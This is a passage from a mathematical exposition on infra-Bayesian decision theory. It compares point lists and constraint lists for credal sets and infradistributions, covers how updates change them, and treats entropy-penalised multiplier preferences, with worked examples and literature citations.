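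The question arose from Kosoy's observation that an agent with a crisp belief and utility linear in money always does best to stake all it can or nothing on a single bet. An agent with a non-crisp belief can do best with a stake in between. Her example has two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the set generated by three times certainty of 0 and one times certainty of 1. An agent with half a dollar can bet any part of it on either outcome at even odds. If it stakes x on outcome 1, the two points give 3(1/2 − x) and 1/2 + x. The smaller of these is highest at x = 1/4, so the agent stakes a quarter of a dollar and values its position at 3/4.

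The same is true of the updated urn. If yellow would have paid 0.3, the best division is 0.7 on red and 0.3 on black. With a crisp belief about red and black, the best division would be everything on one colour or half on each, except where several divisions tie.

Kosoy answered that a crisp belief guarantees the agent a certain expected utility if the true distribution is in the set, and nothing otherwise. With a non-crisp belief, the guaranteed amount varies with the true distribution. Such a belief resembles a fuzzy set, to which things can belong by degrees, hence the word "crisp".

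We can test this reading on the urn with g = 0. The black end became (1, 2; 0), which is three times the distribution (1/3, 2/3). The belief guarantees at least the worst case over the set. If the remaining balls are one-third red and two-thirds black, this point limits that worst case to at most three times the ordinary expected value. If they are all red, the limit is the ordinary expected value.

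If the belief began as a credal set, the reader's question also has a more direct answer, because every minimal point of the updated urn comes from one composition of the urn. With a fraction t of black balls, the raw update gives (1/3, t; g(2/3 − t)). The weights 1/3 and t describe the urn, and the last term, b, is the prize for yellow, g, multiplied by the fraction of yellow balls. Reality determines the set of compositions, the rules of the game determine g, and the update adds no other assumption. The question is harder for an agent whose belief was non-crisp from the beginning, since there may be no earlier credal set to trace it back to. Kosoy says that for homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive beliefs, one can define the degrees of membership formally and treat the belief as a fuzzy set of distributions. The urn with g = 1/2 is none of the three, so its meaning has to come from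 the original credal set and the update that changed it.

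## Bounds on many probabilities: points against constraints

The urn left one number unknown, so its credal set was a line segment with two ends. When an agent is unsure of many probabilities at once, the point list can be far longer than the constraint list. A simple belief of this kind covers n outcomes and puts the probability of each within e of 1/n, where e is at most 1/n:

1/n − e ≤ p(x) ≤ 1/n + e for every outcome x.

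The constraint list consists of these 2n inequalities, the equation that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and b ≥ 0.

A distribution is not an extreme point if two of its outcomes lie strictly between their bounds. We can shift a little probability in either direction between them and stay inside the set, so the distribution is halfway between two others. An extreme point can therefore have at most one outcome strictly between its bounds. If n is even, that outcome must be at a bound too. The other n − 1 outcomes each deviate from 1/n by e in one direction or the other, and an odd number of such deviations adds up to an odd multiple of e, so the last outcome must also deviate by exactly e for the total to be zero. Half the outcomes are then at the upper bound and half at the lower, so there are "n choose n/2" extreme points, one for each choice of the upper half.

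For n = 10 this is 252, and for n = 20 it is 184,756. With 20 outcomes, the point list takes almost 3.9 million numbers, while the 42 constraints take 924, most of them zeros. For this reason, Eastwood and Yanushkevich (2020), in *Information Fusion on Belief Networks*, use probability intervals rather than lists of extreme points to combine readings from several sensors.

The agent can also answer a query without the point list. It gives every outcome its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability in order of increasing payoff, filling each outcome to its upper bound before moving to the next. Škulj (2022), in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities*, works through a case with four outcomes, each with a probability between 1/5 and 1/3, and payoffs (4, 1, 3, 2). The worst case gives 1/3 to the outcome that pays 1, 4/15 to the outcome that pays 2, and 1/5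 to each of the others, for a value of 34/15. Apart from sorting the payoffs, the computation takes time proportional to n.

The agent can sometimes reuse the result. The same distribution remains the worst case whenever the outcome between its bounds has a payoff at least as high as the outcome at its upper bound, and no higher than either of the two outcomes at their lower bounds. On such payoffs, h is linear, so the agent can add their values without minimising again. Škulj's second function, (1, −1, 2, 0), meets the condition and is worth 4/15, so the sum of the two functions is worth 38/15.

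### The longest possible lists

Symmetric bounds on an even number of outcomes give relatively few extreme points. With nine outcomes, each extreme point has one outcome at exactly 1/9, four at the upper bound and four at the lower, which gives 9 × 70 = 630 extreme points, more than for ten outcomes. Ten outcomes can have even more if the bounds are slightly asymmetric. Škulj uses a lower bound of 1/11 and an upper bound of 1/9, so each extreme point has five outcomes at the lower bound, four at the upper, and one at 10/99. There are ten choices for the outcome at 10/99 and 126 ways to divide the other nine, which gives 1,260 extreme points.

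No set of intervals on ten outcomes has more. Every ordering of the outcomes by payoff leads the query procedure to one extreme point, and there are 10! orderings. A point with u outcomes at their upper bounds, l at their lower bounds and one in between is the answer for every ordering that puts the u first and the l last, which makes u! × l! orderings. Since u + l = 9, this product is at least 4! × 5! = 2,880, and 10! divided by 2,880 is 1,260. (A point with no outcome in between uses up even more orderings.)

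The number of inequalities says little about the length of the point list. Each of these beliefs about ten outcomes has the same twenty bounds to store:

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Extreme points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1/20 | 1/9 | 90 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 252 |
| 1/11 | 1/9 | 1,260 |

The top row is total ignorance, and the third is the symmetric belief with e = 1/10.

An agent may also have bounds on events that contain several outcomes, such as "red or black has probability at least 1/2". A *coherent lower probability* gives every event a lower bound that some distribution in the set attains. For ten outcomes there are 1,022 events besides the impossible and the certain one, so the constraint list is long, but the point list can be much longer. Wallner (2005) proved in *Maximal Number of Vertices of Polytopes Defined by F-Probabilities* that its maximum length for n outcomes is exactly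 n!, which is 3,628,800 for n = 10. Kurt Weichselberger had conjectured this in the early 1990s.

The case that reaches the maximum was known long before, and Wallner cites Shapley's 1971 paper on cooperative games for it. In this case the lower probabilities are *2-monotone*, meaning that the lower bounds for any two events A and B add up to no more than the lower bounds for "A and B" and "A or B" together. Each ordering of the outcomes then gives an extreme point. The first outcome gets its own lower bound as its probability, and each later one gets the amount by which adding it raises the lower bound of the set of outcomes so far. If every event with j of the n outcomes has lower bound (j/n)², all these points are different. With three outcomes, they are the six arrangements of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9.

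Wallner's proof for the general case compares volumes. At each extreme point, n of the constraints hold exactly, and the bets that pay 1 on the corresponding events are linearly independent. Wallner represents the point by the simplex (a triangle generalised to n dimensions) whose corners are the zero function and these n bets. Every payoff function inside the simplex is a sum of positive multiples of the n bets, and the extreme point is its only worst case, so the simplices of different extreme points do not overlap. Each simplex lies in the unit cube and has a volume of at least 1/n!, because its volume is 1/n! times the size of a non-zero whole-number determinant. The cube has volume 1, so there are at most n! extreme points.

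For narrower classes, the count can be exact. *On the Number and Characterization of the Extreme Points of the Core* (Schollmeyer, 2015) gives a formula for necessity measures, which are lower probabilities in which the bound for "A and B" is always the smaller of the bounds for A and B.

### Finding the points from the constraints

Even when the list of points is short, finding it can be hard. The textbook method picks enough constraints to determine a single point, solves them as equations, and checks whether the solution satisfies the remaining constraints. For ten outcomes with interval bounds, each candidate point is determined by nine of the twenty inequalities and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. There are 167,960 ways to choose the nine inequalities, but the list has at most 1,260 points. Interval bounds have enough structure to avoid this search, but an arbitrary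 list of constraints may not.

Computer scientists call the general problem *vertex enumeration*. Since the answer can be exponentially long, they count an algorithm as efficient if its running time is polynomial in the combined length of the input and output. *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard* (Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues, 2008) proved that no such algorithm exists for unbounded polyhedra unless P = NP. Deciding whether a partial list is missing a vertex is NP-hard, so the difficulty lies in knowing when to stop. *Characterization of the vertices and extreme directions of the negative cycle polyhedron* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2008) extended the result to unbounded polyhedra whose vertices have only the coordinates 0 and 1. Efficient algorithms do exist for bounded polyhedra with such vertices.

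Credal sets are bounded, and Khachiyan and colleagues left the question open for bounded polyhedra in general. Infradistributions are unbounded, since b can be arbitrarily large, but the hardness theorem still doesn't apply to them. Khachiyan and colleagues point out that a projective transformation turns any unbounded polyhedron into a bounded one, with an extra vertex for each extreme direction in which the original extends to infinity. If λ is bounded, an infradistribution has only one such direction, that of increasing b, so the transformation adds a single vertex. Listing an infradistribution's extreme points is therefore no harder than listing those of a bounded polyhedron.

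A related task, listing every extreme point under which a given plan loses money, is NP-hard even for credal sets. Khachiyan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to list the vertices of a bounded polyhedron that lie on one side of a plane, and the polyhedron in their proof is a credal set. Its outcomes are the arrows of a network, and its members are the distributions that put as much probability on the arrows into each node as on the arrows out of it. Each extreme point spreads its probability evenly over one closed loop. If every arrow has a positive or negative payoff, the extreme points that give a loss correspond to the loops with a negative total. A maximin agent can avoid listing them because it needs only the worst value, which it can find in polynomial time by solving a linear program.

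### Why an update adds no extreme points

An agent that already has a point list can update the list without enumerating anything. Let M₁, …, M_K be the extreme minimal points of the old belief H, and let T be the raw update for a fixed L and g, which sends (m, b) to (mL, b + m((1 − L)g)). T is linear, so it sends a mixture of a-measures to the same mixture of their images. It also leaves unchanged every pair of the form (0, c), the form that upper completion adds.

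Every member of H is a mixture of points on the list plus some (0, c) with c ≥ 0. Applying T, we find that every member Q of the updated set has the form

Q = w₁T(M₁) + … + w_K T(M_K) + (0, c),

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. Now suppose that Q is extreme. If c were positive, Q would be halfway between Q − (0, c) and Q + (0, c), which both belong to the updated set, so c must be 0. That makes Q a mixture of the images T(M₁), …, T(M_K). Since Q is extreme, every image with a positive weight must be Q itself. Each extreme point of the result is therefore the image of an old one, and a list of K points has at most K points after the update. Normalising treats every member alike, so it does not change which points are extreme.

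The result also holds when the list is infinite, as for the disc of distributions around the uniform one. Consider all members of H that T sends to an extreme point Q. If one of them is a mixture of two members of H, then Q is the same mixture of their images, and since Q is extreme, T must send both of them to Q as well. The members that T sends to Q thus form a face of H, and an extreme point of a face is an extreme point of the whole set. (This face has one, because H is closed and contains no complete straight line.)

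Aryal and colleagues rely on this result when their program updates only the points it already has. The proof requires the same L and g for all of H. If g varies with the agent's policy, each policy has its own T and its own updated list.

The list can become much shorter. Take the symmetric belief about twenty outcomes, and suppose the agent learns that one of the first ten has occurred. The ten excluded outcomes can absorb any surplus or shortfall among the first ten, so the weights of the first ten now range over their intervals independently. The result is a ten-dimensional box with 20 inequalities and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, down from 40 inequalities and 184,756 points. If g has the same value on every excluded outcome, the raw update has the rule

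h(f) = g + sum over the ten outcomes of [ (f(x) − g)/20 − e |f(x) − g| ].

The worst case gives an outcome its lower weight if its payoff is above g, and its upper weight if its payoff is below g. For payoffs in [0, 1], the pattern is the same as in Ellsberg's urn. When g = 0, every payoff is at least g, so only the corner with all the lower weights matters. When g = 1, only the corner with all the upper weights matters. When g is strictly between 0 and 1, each of the 1,024 corners is the worst case for some choice of payoffs.

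### An update that multiplies constraints

Constraint lists have no such guarantee. Forgetting the weights on excluded outcomes is a projection, like casting a solid's shadow on a wall, and the shadow can have more sides than the solid has faces. The example below was made for this comparison and is not from the literature.

Let there be k outcomes that remain possible, with probabilities x₁, …, x_k, and k outcomes that the observation will rule out, with probabilities y₁, …, y_k. One further outcome, also to be ruled out, takes up whatever probability is left. The agent believes that each xᵢ is near some value c, and that the yᵢ limit the errors:

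yᵢ ≥ |xᵢ − c| for each i, and y₁ + … + y_k ≤ d.

Each absolute value is two inequalities, yᵢ ≥ xᵢ − c and yᵢ ≥ c − xᵢ, so there are 2k + 1 inequalities in all. If c ≥ d and kc + 2d ≤ 1, they already guarantee that no probability is negative. There are also 2k + 1 extreme points. One has every xᵢ equal to c and every yᵢ equal to 0. Each of the others changes a single pair, to xᵢ = c + d or xᵢ = c − d, with yᵢ = d, and leaves the remaining pairs at xᵢ = c and yᵢ = 0.

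Now the agent observes that one of the x outcomes has occurred, and makes the raw update with g = 0. Suitable values of y exist exactly when

|x₁ − c| + … + |x_k − c| ≤ d,

so this condition describes the updated weights. Its extreme points are the 2k points with a single xᵢ moved up or down by d. The old point with every xᵢ equal to c now lies halfway between two of these, so it drops out. To write the condition as linear inequalities, we need one for each way of putting a plus or a minus in front of the k differences:

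±(x₁ − c) ± … ± (x_k − c) ≤ d.

That makes 2ᵏ inequalities. With k = 10, the constraint list grows from 21 inequalities to 1,024, while the point list shrinks from 21 points to 20. Both inequality counts leave out the equation for the total and b ≥ 0. Storing the inequalities takes 12,288 numbers instead of 483, and storing the points takes 220 instead of 462.

For k = 3, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1, everything is small enough to check. The seven extreme points before the update are:

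| x₁, x₂, x₃ | y₁, y₂, y₃ | Remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.4 |

After the update, the last six rows of the first column are the corners of an octahedron. Its eight faces come from four pairs of inequalities:

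0.5 ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.7

0.1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ 0.3

0.1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.3

0.1 ≤ −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.3

None of the eight inequalities is redundant. For example, the point (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) is outside the octahedron because its coordinates add up to 0.75, but it satisfies the other seven inequalities. The same argument works for every k and every choice of signs, because moving each xᵢ from c by slightly more than d/k in the direction of its sign violates the inequality with those signs and no other.

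The growth comes from eliminating the y variables one at a time. To eliminate y₁, we combine every lower limit on it with every upper limit. The two lower limits are x₁ − c and c − x₁, and the only upper limit comes from the budget d, so two new inequalities replace these three. Both new inequalities contain y₂, so eliminating y₂ turns two budget inequalities into four, and each later step doubles them again. After j steps there are 2(k − j) + 2ʲ inequalities. For k = 10 the count runs 21, 20, 20, 22, 28, 42, 72, 134, 260, 514, 1,024. The first two eliminations don't lengthen the list, but the last one nearly doubles it.

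Choosing a constant g other than 0 does not reduce the number of inequalities. The excluded outcomes then contribute b = g(1 − x₁ − … − x_k), which depends only on the x values, and the agent still needs all 2ᵏ inequalities for the weights, plus one for b.

With k = 10, this belief is the ten-dimensional counterpart of the octahedron, which has 20 points and 1,024 inequalities. Those counts are reversed for the box from the updated interval belief, which has 1,024 points and 20 inequalities. An agent that stores every belief as points, or every belief as inequalities, will need a list of 1,024 entries for one of these two.

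### Keeping the excluded outcomes as variables

The agent can avoid the 1,024 inequalities by leaving the y variables in place. To evaluate a plan f after the observation, it minimises

f₁x₁ + … + f_k x_k

over both x and y, subject to the original 2k + 1 inequalities. The yᵢ have become *auxiliary variables*. They do not affect the payoff directly, and serve only to say which values of x the agent should consider. For k = 10, this is a linear program with 20 unknowns and 21 inequalities.

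We can solve this one by hand. The cheapest way to lower the value is to spend the whole budget d on the outcome with the largest payoff, positive or negative, which gives

h(f) = c(f₁ + … + f_k) − d max |fᵢ|.

For k = 3 and f = (1, 2, 0), the worst case lowers x₂ to 0.1, and the value is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. So a belief that takes 1,024 inequalities when written in x alone also has a one-line rule.

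The method works for any constraint list, any observation and any g. The agent keeps the old constraints and, for each f, minimises m(Lf + (1 − L)g) + b subject to them. This defers computation in the same way that makes updating a rule fast. After further observations with the same g, the agent multiplies the L functions together and never adds a constraint. However, it cannot drop the excluded outcomes, so the linear program stays as large as it was at the beginning. After many observations, an agent with a point list may have only a few weights left for each point.

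The agent can eliminate some auxiliary variables and keep the rest. If a variable appears in an equation, the agent can eliminate it by substitution, as it did with the yellow balls in the urn, and this adds no inequalities. It can also eliminate variables while the list stays short, which in the example with k = 10 means stopping after two.

Another option is to accept a looser belief. Eastwood and Yanushkevich found that combining sources is much harder when the result has to be of a restricted type, such as intervals, than when the agent uses lists of extreme points. They allow approximations that satisfy a *containment property*, which requires the combined set to include every distribution obtainable by combining members of the original sets. Similarly, the agent could replace the 1,024 inequalities with the 20 bounds c − d ≤ xᵢ ≤ c + d, which define a box containing the original set.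 The box still gives a valid lower bound for every plan, but the bound can be poor. With k = 10, c = 0.08 and d = 0.05, a plan that pays 1 on every remaining outcome has a raw value of 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. The box gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because it limits each error to 0.05 but no longer limits their total to 0.05, so all ten probabilities can be lowered by 0.05 at once.

### Removing redundant points

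An update never adds extreme points, but it can leave entries on the list that are no longer extreme, such as the point (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) in the octahedron. A linear program can test for this, one entry at a time.

Suppose the updated list has K entries (mᵢ, bᵢ) over k remaining outcomes. To test entry j, the agent looks for non-negative weights wᵢ on the other entries that satisfy

sum of wᵢ = 1, sum of wᵢmᵢ = mⱼ, and sum of wᵢbᵢ ≤ bⱼ.

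If such weights exist, the mixture has the same measure as entry j, and its b is no larger. So for every plan, at least one of the other entries gives a value no higher than entry j's, and the agent can delete entry j. If no such weights exist, linear programming duality implies that entry j gives a strictly lower value than all the others for some plan f, so the agent has to keep it.

In the octahedron, the entry (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) is redundant because it is the average of (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.2). The entry (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) is needed because it gives −0.3 for the plan f = (−1, 0, 0), while every other entry gives at least −0.2.

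When payoffs lie in [0, 1], more entries are redundant, and it is more convenient to test for them by searching for f. The agent looks for a plan f with all its payoffs in [0, 1] for which entry j is strictly lowest, and deletes the entry if no such plan exists. This search is also a linear program, and its unknowns are the k payoffs and one margin.

Each test by mixture is a linear program with K − 1 unknowns and k + 2 conditions, and testing the whole list takes K of these programs. For the box with 1,024 corners, the agent solves 1,024 programs with 1,023 unknowns each and removes nothing. Starting from the full 184,756 images would take far more computation, although nearly all of them are duplicates. A corner with five weights up and five down, for example, is the image of 252 old points. Sorting the list finds exact duplicates much faster, so the agent should do that first. It must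 also delete entries one at a time, because two identical entries each make the other redundant, and testing both against the original list would remove both.

A better procedure uses a linear program to compare each entry only with those the agent already knows are necessary. If a mixture of these is at least as low, the agent deletes the entry. Otherwise the program supplies a plan f for which the entry is lower than all of them. The agent then evaluates f on every undecided entry and marks the lowest as necessary. If several tie, it needs a rule for choosing an extreme one. Each linear program settles one entry, so there are still at most K of them, but none has more unknowns than the final list has points. If 1,000 entries reduce to 20, for example, each program has at most 20 unknowns.

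Whether to test for redundant entries depends on how many plans the agent compares. A redundant entry adds only about k multiplications to every query. It also stays redundant after later updates, because T sends the mixture that made it redundant to a mixture of the new entries that has the same measure as the updated entry and a b that is no larger. The agent can let redundant entries accumulate over several observations and test the list only when queries become slow.

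## An entropy-penalised belief: infinitely many points, one formula

The box and the octahedron each have a short list of one kind and a long list of the other. Other beliefs, like the disc of distributions around the uniform one, have no finite list of either kind, so an agent can store them exactly only as a rule that defines them.

Suppose an agent has a best guess p about the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. It takes every other distribution q into account too, with a penalty that grows as q moves away from p:

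h(f) = min over q of [ q(f) + KL(q, p)/t ].

Here KL(q, p) is the *relative entropy* of q with respect to p, the sum over x of q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ), where log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise. The parameter t is positive, and a larger t makes the penalty smaller. We assume p gives every outcome a positive probability.

The minimum runs over infinitely many distributions, but it has a closed form:

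h(f) = −(1/t) log Z, where Z = sum over x of p(x) exp(−t f(x)).

To see why, define the *tilted distribution* q_f(x) = p(x) exp(−t f(x))/Z, which moves probability towards outcomes with low payoffs. Writing out KL(q, q_f) and rearranging gives

q(f) + KL(q, p)/t = −(1/t) log Z + KL(q, q_f)/t.

The last term is the only one on the right that depends on q, and it is 0 exactly when q = q_f, so the tilted distribution is the unique worst case. With p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and t = 1, a bet that pays 1 on the first outcome averages 0.5 under p. The tilted distribution gives that outcome a probability of 0.269 and has a penalty of 0.111, so the bet is worth 0.269 + 0.111 = 0.380.

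h satisfies the conditions on an expectation functional. It is concave and monotone because it is a minimum of averages plus constants. It is normalised because h(c) = c for any constant c. Adding c to any f adds c to h(f), which together with monotonicity gives a Lipschitz constant of 1.

By duality, the lowest b that a measure m can have is the largest value of h(f) − m(f). If the total weight of m is not 1, adding constants to f makes this difference as large as we like, so no b is enough. If m is a probability distribution q, the identity above turns the difference into [ KL(q, p) − KL(q, q_f) ]/t. We can make the second term 0, or as close to 0 as we like, by choosing f so that q_f approaches q. The minimal points are therefore the pairs

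(q, KL(q, p)/t), one for every distribution q.

Every minimal point is extreme, because relative entropy is strictly convex, so a mixture of two different minimal points always lies above the surface. The lists of points and constraints are therefore both infinite, but the rule needs only n + 1 numbers, the n weights of p plus t. The belief is C-additive because every minimal point has total weight 1, but it isn't crisp because only p has b = 0.

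### Multiplier and variational preferences

The formula comes from macroeconomics, where Hansen and Sargent proposed it in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001) for decision makers who cannot tell similar statistical models apart. Economists call the resulting choices *multiplier preferences* and write θ for 1/t. Strzalecki interprets θ in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) as the decision maker's trust in the reference distribution. As t approaches 0, trust becomes complete and h(f) approaches the ordinary average p(f), while as t grows, h(f) approaches the lowest payoff.

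A crisp relative of this belief limits the relative entropy instead of charging for it. It is the credal set of all q with KL(q, p) ≤ η, for some fixed η. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, also use relative entropy to constrain the errors that a decision maker fears, and connect the resulting problems to worst-case expected utility. Introducing a multiplier for the constraint gives the rule

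h(f) = max over t > 0 of [ −(1/t) log Z − η/t ],

so each query requires a search over one number. Strzalecki notes that applied work uses the penalty version because it is easier to handle.

Other penalties can replace relative entropy. *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) characterises the preferences that rank options by the minimum, over probability distributions q, of expected utility plus a penalty c(q). The penalty must be convex and lower semicontinuous (it can't jump upwards in the limit), with a minimum of 0. On a finite X, these preferences are exactly the C-additive infradistributions, with c(q) as the lowest b for each q. Convexity of c makes the set convex, semicontinuity makes it closed, and the minimum of 0 gives h(0) = 0. Maccheroni and colleagues had therefore described a large class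 of non-crisp infradistributions fourteen years before the name existed, though as preferences and without the infra-Bayesian update.

### The update

Let the agent observe a plain event E. The raw update replaces f by g on the ruled-out outcomes, which gives

−(1/t) log( sum over E of p(x) exp(−t f(x)) + K ),

where K is the sum of p(x) exp(−t g(x)) over the ruled-out outcomes. However many of these there are, and however g varies among them, they enter only through K. Together they act like one outcome of weight K that always pays 0. If k outcomes remain, the agent stores their k weights, K and t. A later observation moves more terms from the first sum into K, so the formula never grows.

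We now rule out the third outcome in the example with p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and t = 1. We write each bet as (payoff on the first outcome, payoff on the second).

| | g = 0 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.250 | 0.092 |
| Raw value of (0, 0) | 0 | 0.172 |
| Raw value of (1, 1) | 0.643 | 1 |
| Normalising factor P | 0.643 | 0.828 |
| Normalised value of (1, 0) | 0.591 | 0.568 |
| Normalised value of (0, 1) | 0.268 | 0.251 |

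If g rises without limit, K vanishes, and the normalised update is the original formula with p replaced by its Bayesian conditional, (2/3, 1/3). The two bets are then worth 0.547 and 0.237. If g falls without limit, their values approach the conditional probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3.

The updated belief is no longer C-additive. With g = 0, a payoff of 2 on both remaining outcomes has a normalised value of only 1.63. The point that was certain of the third outcome had a penalty of log 4, and the update turns it into ((0, 0); 1.386), so no bet on the first two outcomes can have a raw value above 1.386.

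### When the off-history value changes the choice

In the table, g changes how much each bet is worth but not which is better. This is true for every pair of bets and every plain event, because the raw value depends on f only through the sum over E and always decreases as that sum increases. For example, an agent dividing a stake of 1 between the two outcomes does best with about 0.847 on the first, whatever g is.

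Economists call this property Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two acts agree outside an event, the preference between them doesn't depend on the outcomes they share outside it. Strzalecki proved that when at least three separate events matter to the agent, multiplier preferences are the only variational preferences that satisfy the principle, with ordinary expected utility as a limiting case. So for any other C-additive belief that meets this condition, some change in the off-history value reverses a choice.

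As Ellsberg's urn showed, an agent can't make Ellsberg's choices, keep to its plans and ignore the prize for yellow all at once. An agent with an entropy-penalised belief about the ball's colour keeps to its plans and ignores the prize, so it can't make Ellsberg's choices. It ranks acts exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with probabilities p and utility −exp(−tf) would.

But Strzalecki shows that multiplier preferences can produce a two-urn version of Ellsberg's choices. One urn has equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other has an unknown mixture. The decision maker averages over the known chances before applying the penalty to the unknown ones. With t = 1 and equal reference probabilities for red and black, a bet that pays 1 is worth 0.5 on the known urn and 0.380 on the unknown urn.

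The same method works for the three-colour urn if the outcomes are the urn's possible compositions instead of the colours. Suppose the reference distribution gives probability 1/2 to an urn with no black balls and 1/2 to an urn with no yellow balls. A bet on red has an average payoff of 1/3 in both urns, so it is worth 1/3. A bet on black averages 0 in the first urn and 2/3 in the second, so with t = 1 it is worth 0.279, and the agent prefers red. If yellow also pays 1, a bet on black averages 2/3 in both urns and is worth 2/3, but a bet on red is worth only 0.612, so the agent prefers black. These are Ellsberg's choices, and an agent that keeps to them after learning that the ball is not yellow has to let the prize for yellow affect its bet.

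This doesn't contradict the result for plain events. Both compositions are still possible after "not yellow", but they gave it different probabilities, 1/3 and 1. With such graded likelihoods, the raw update is

−(1/t) log( sum over x of p(x) exp(−t(1 − L(x))g(x)) exp(−t L(x) f(x)) ),

where g changes the weight of each remaining outcome. The agent now has to store L(x) and a new weight for each outcome, but later observations only change these numbers.

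### Deferring the update of any rule

An agent that stores any other rule can also defer its updates. A long sequence of observations takes no more memory than a single observation, because the substitutions merge into one.

The agent keeps two functions on the outcomes, a multiplier A and an offset B, and answers each query with the original rule evaluated at Af + B. At the start A is 1 everywhere and B is 0. When an observation arrives with likelihood L and off-history value g, the agent replaces f by Lf + (1 − L)g inside the old expression:

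A( Lf + (1 − L)g ) + B = (AL) f + [ B + A(1 − L)g ].

So A becomes AL, and B increases by A(1 − L)g. After a thousand observations the agent still stores 2n numbers besides its original rule, and answering a query takes one substitution.

The value g can change between updates. With plain events, each outcome keeps the off-history value that applied when the agent ruled it out. If g never changes, B is always (1 − A)g, so only A needs updating. Normalising at every step gives the same result as normalising once at the end, because each normalisation shifts and rescales all values together and the last one cancels the earlier ones. The agent can therefore normalise once, when it needs to, using the original rule's values at B and at A + B.

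The agent defers evaluating the old rule on outcomes that can no longer happen. Suppose it began with 1,000 outcomes, 10 remain, and it wants to compare 10,000 plans. The original entropy formula takes 1,000 exponentials per plan, or ten million in total. If the agent first collapses the ruled-out outcomes into K, it computes 990 exponentials once and 10 per plan, or 100,990 in total.

Other rules simplify to different degrees. The rule for a disc of distributions around the uniform one uses only the average payoff and the squared deviations from it, so the agent can replace the ruled-out outcomes with two constants, the sum of their g values and the sum of the squares of those values. With interval bounds, the query procedure fills outcomes in order of payoff. If g is constant, the ruled-out outcomes form a single block in that order, but if their values all differ, the agent has to keep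 track of each one's position. A linear program with auxiliary variables may not simplify at all.

### Replacing the formula by a finite list

Some algorithms require a point list, and an agent that uses one has to approximate the entropy-penalised belief by finitely many a-measures. To measure the error, take the largest difference between two functionals over all functions with values in [0, 1]:

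d(h, ĥ) = sup over f of | h(f) − ĥ(f) |.

The limit on f is necessary. Even two slightly different probability distributions disagree by an arbitrarily large amount if payoffs can be arbitrarily large.

If the list consists of minimal points of the true belief, ĥ is never lower than h, because it takes the worst case over fewer points. The identity behind the closed form also gives the exact error. Using a point with distribution q instead of the true worst case q_f raises the value by KL(q, q_f)/t, so the error at f is the smallest of these increases over the list.

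With two outcomes, p = (1/2, 1/2) and t = 1, a list that contains only p has a largest error of 0.120, at the bet (1, 0). A list of two points, with distributions (0.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.62) and b = 0.029 each, has a largest error of 0.029, about a quarter as much. This list gives the function 0 a value of 0.029, so it is not quite normalised, and adding p as a third point corrects that.

For n outcomes, the agent can divide the range of each payoff into N equal parts and store the tilted distribution for the centre of every cell. The difference between a function in a cell and the cell's centre varies by at most 1/N across outcomes, so its variance is at most 1/(4N²). Along the line joining them, the second derivative of h is −t times such a variance, so the error is at most t/(8N²). With ten outcomes, t = 1 and N = 5, the error is at most 0.005, and the list has about 8.7 million different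 points. A better choice of points would shorten the list, but the exact formula has only eleven numbers.

### How an update magnifies the error

Suppose ĥ is within e of h on [0, 1], and g also has values in [0, 1]. The raw update doesn't increase the error, since it only evaluates the functionals at another function in that range. Normalising can. The updated value of f is N_f/P, where N_f is the raw value of f minus the raw value of 0, and P is the same difference for f = 1. Let N̂_f and P̂ be the approximate versions. Each is a difference of two values with errors of at most e, so each is off by at most 2e. We can write

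N_f/P − N̂_f/P̂ = (N_f − N̂_f)/P + (N̂_f/P̂)(P̂ − P)/P.

The ratio N̂_f/P̂ lies between 0 and 1 because ĥ is monotone. The total error is therefore at most 4e/P, provided P̂ is positive.

This bound is simple but loose, because the error in the raw value of 0 appears in both N̂_f and P̂ and partly cancels. Accounting for the cancellation reduces the bound to 2e/P. If ĥ is never below h, as with a list of true minimal points, more of the error cancels and the bound is e/P. In the example with the third outcome ruled out, the bound e/P is 1.56e for g = 0 and 1.21e for g = 1.

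For a single probability distribution, P is the probability of the observation, so unlikely observations magnify the error. In general, P can also be small for a likely observation, if the worst case depends little on what the agent does on that event. An example is an entropy-penalised belief with t = 20 and an event that has probability 1/2 under p. With g = 0, shifting probability onto the ruled-out outcomes incurs only a small penalty and makes the worst case bad whatever the agent does on the event. P is then 0.035, and the bound e/P is about 29e. With g = 1, P is 0.965 for the same event, and the error hardly grows.

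The magnification matters less for choices than these factors suggest. An agent that picks the plan with the highest approximate raw value loses at most 2e in true raw value, or e if the errors are all in one direction. Dividing by P makes this loss look larger, but it enlarges everything else still at stake by the same factor. The magnification does matter if the agent uses the normalised values for something else, such as comparing them with a fixed threshold.

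### Finite approximation of credal sets

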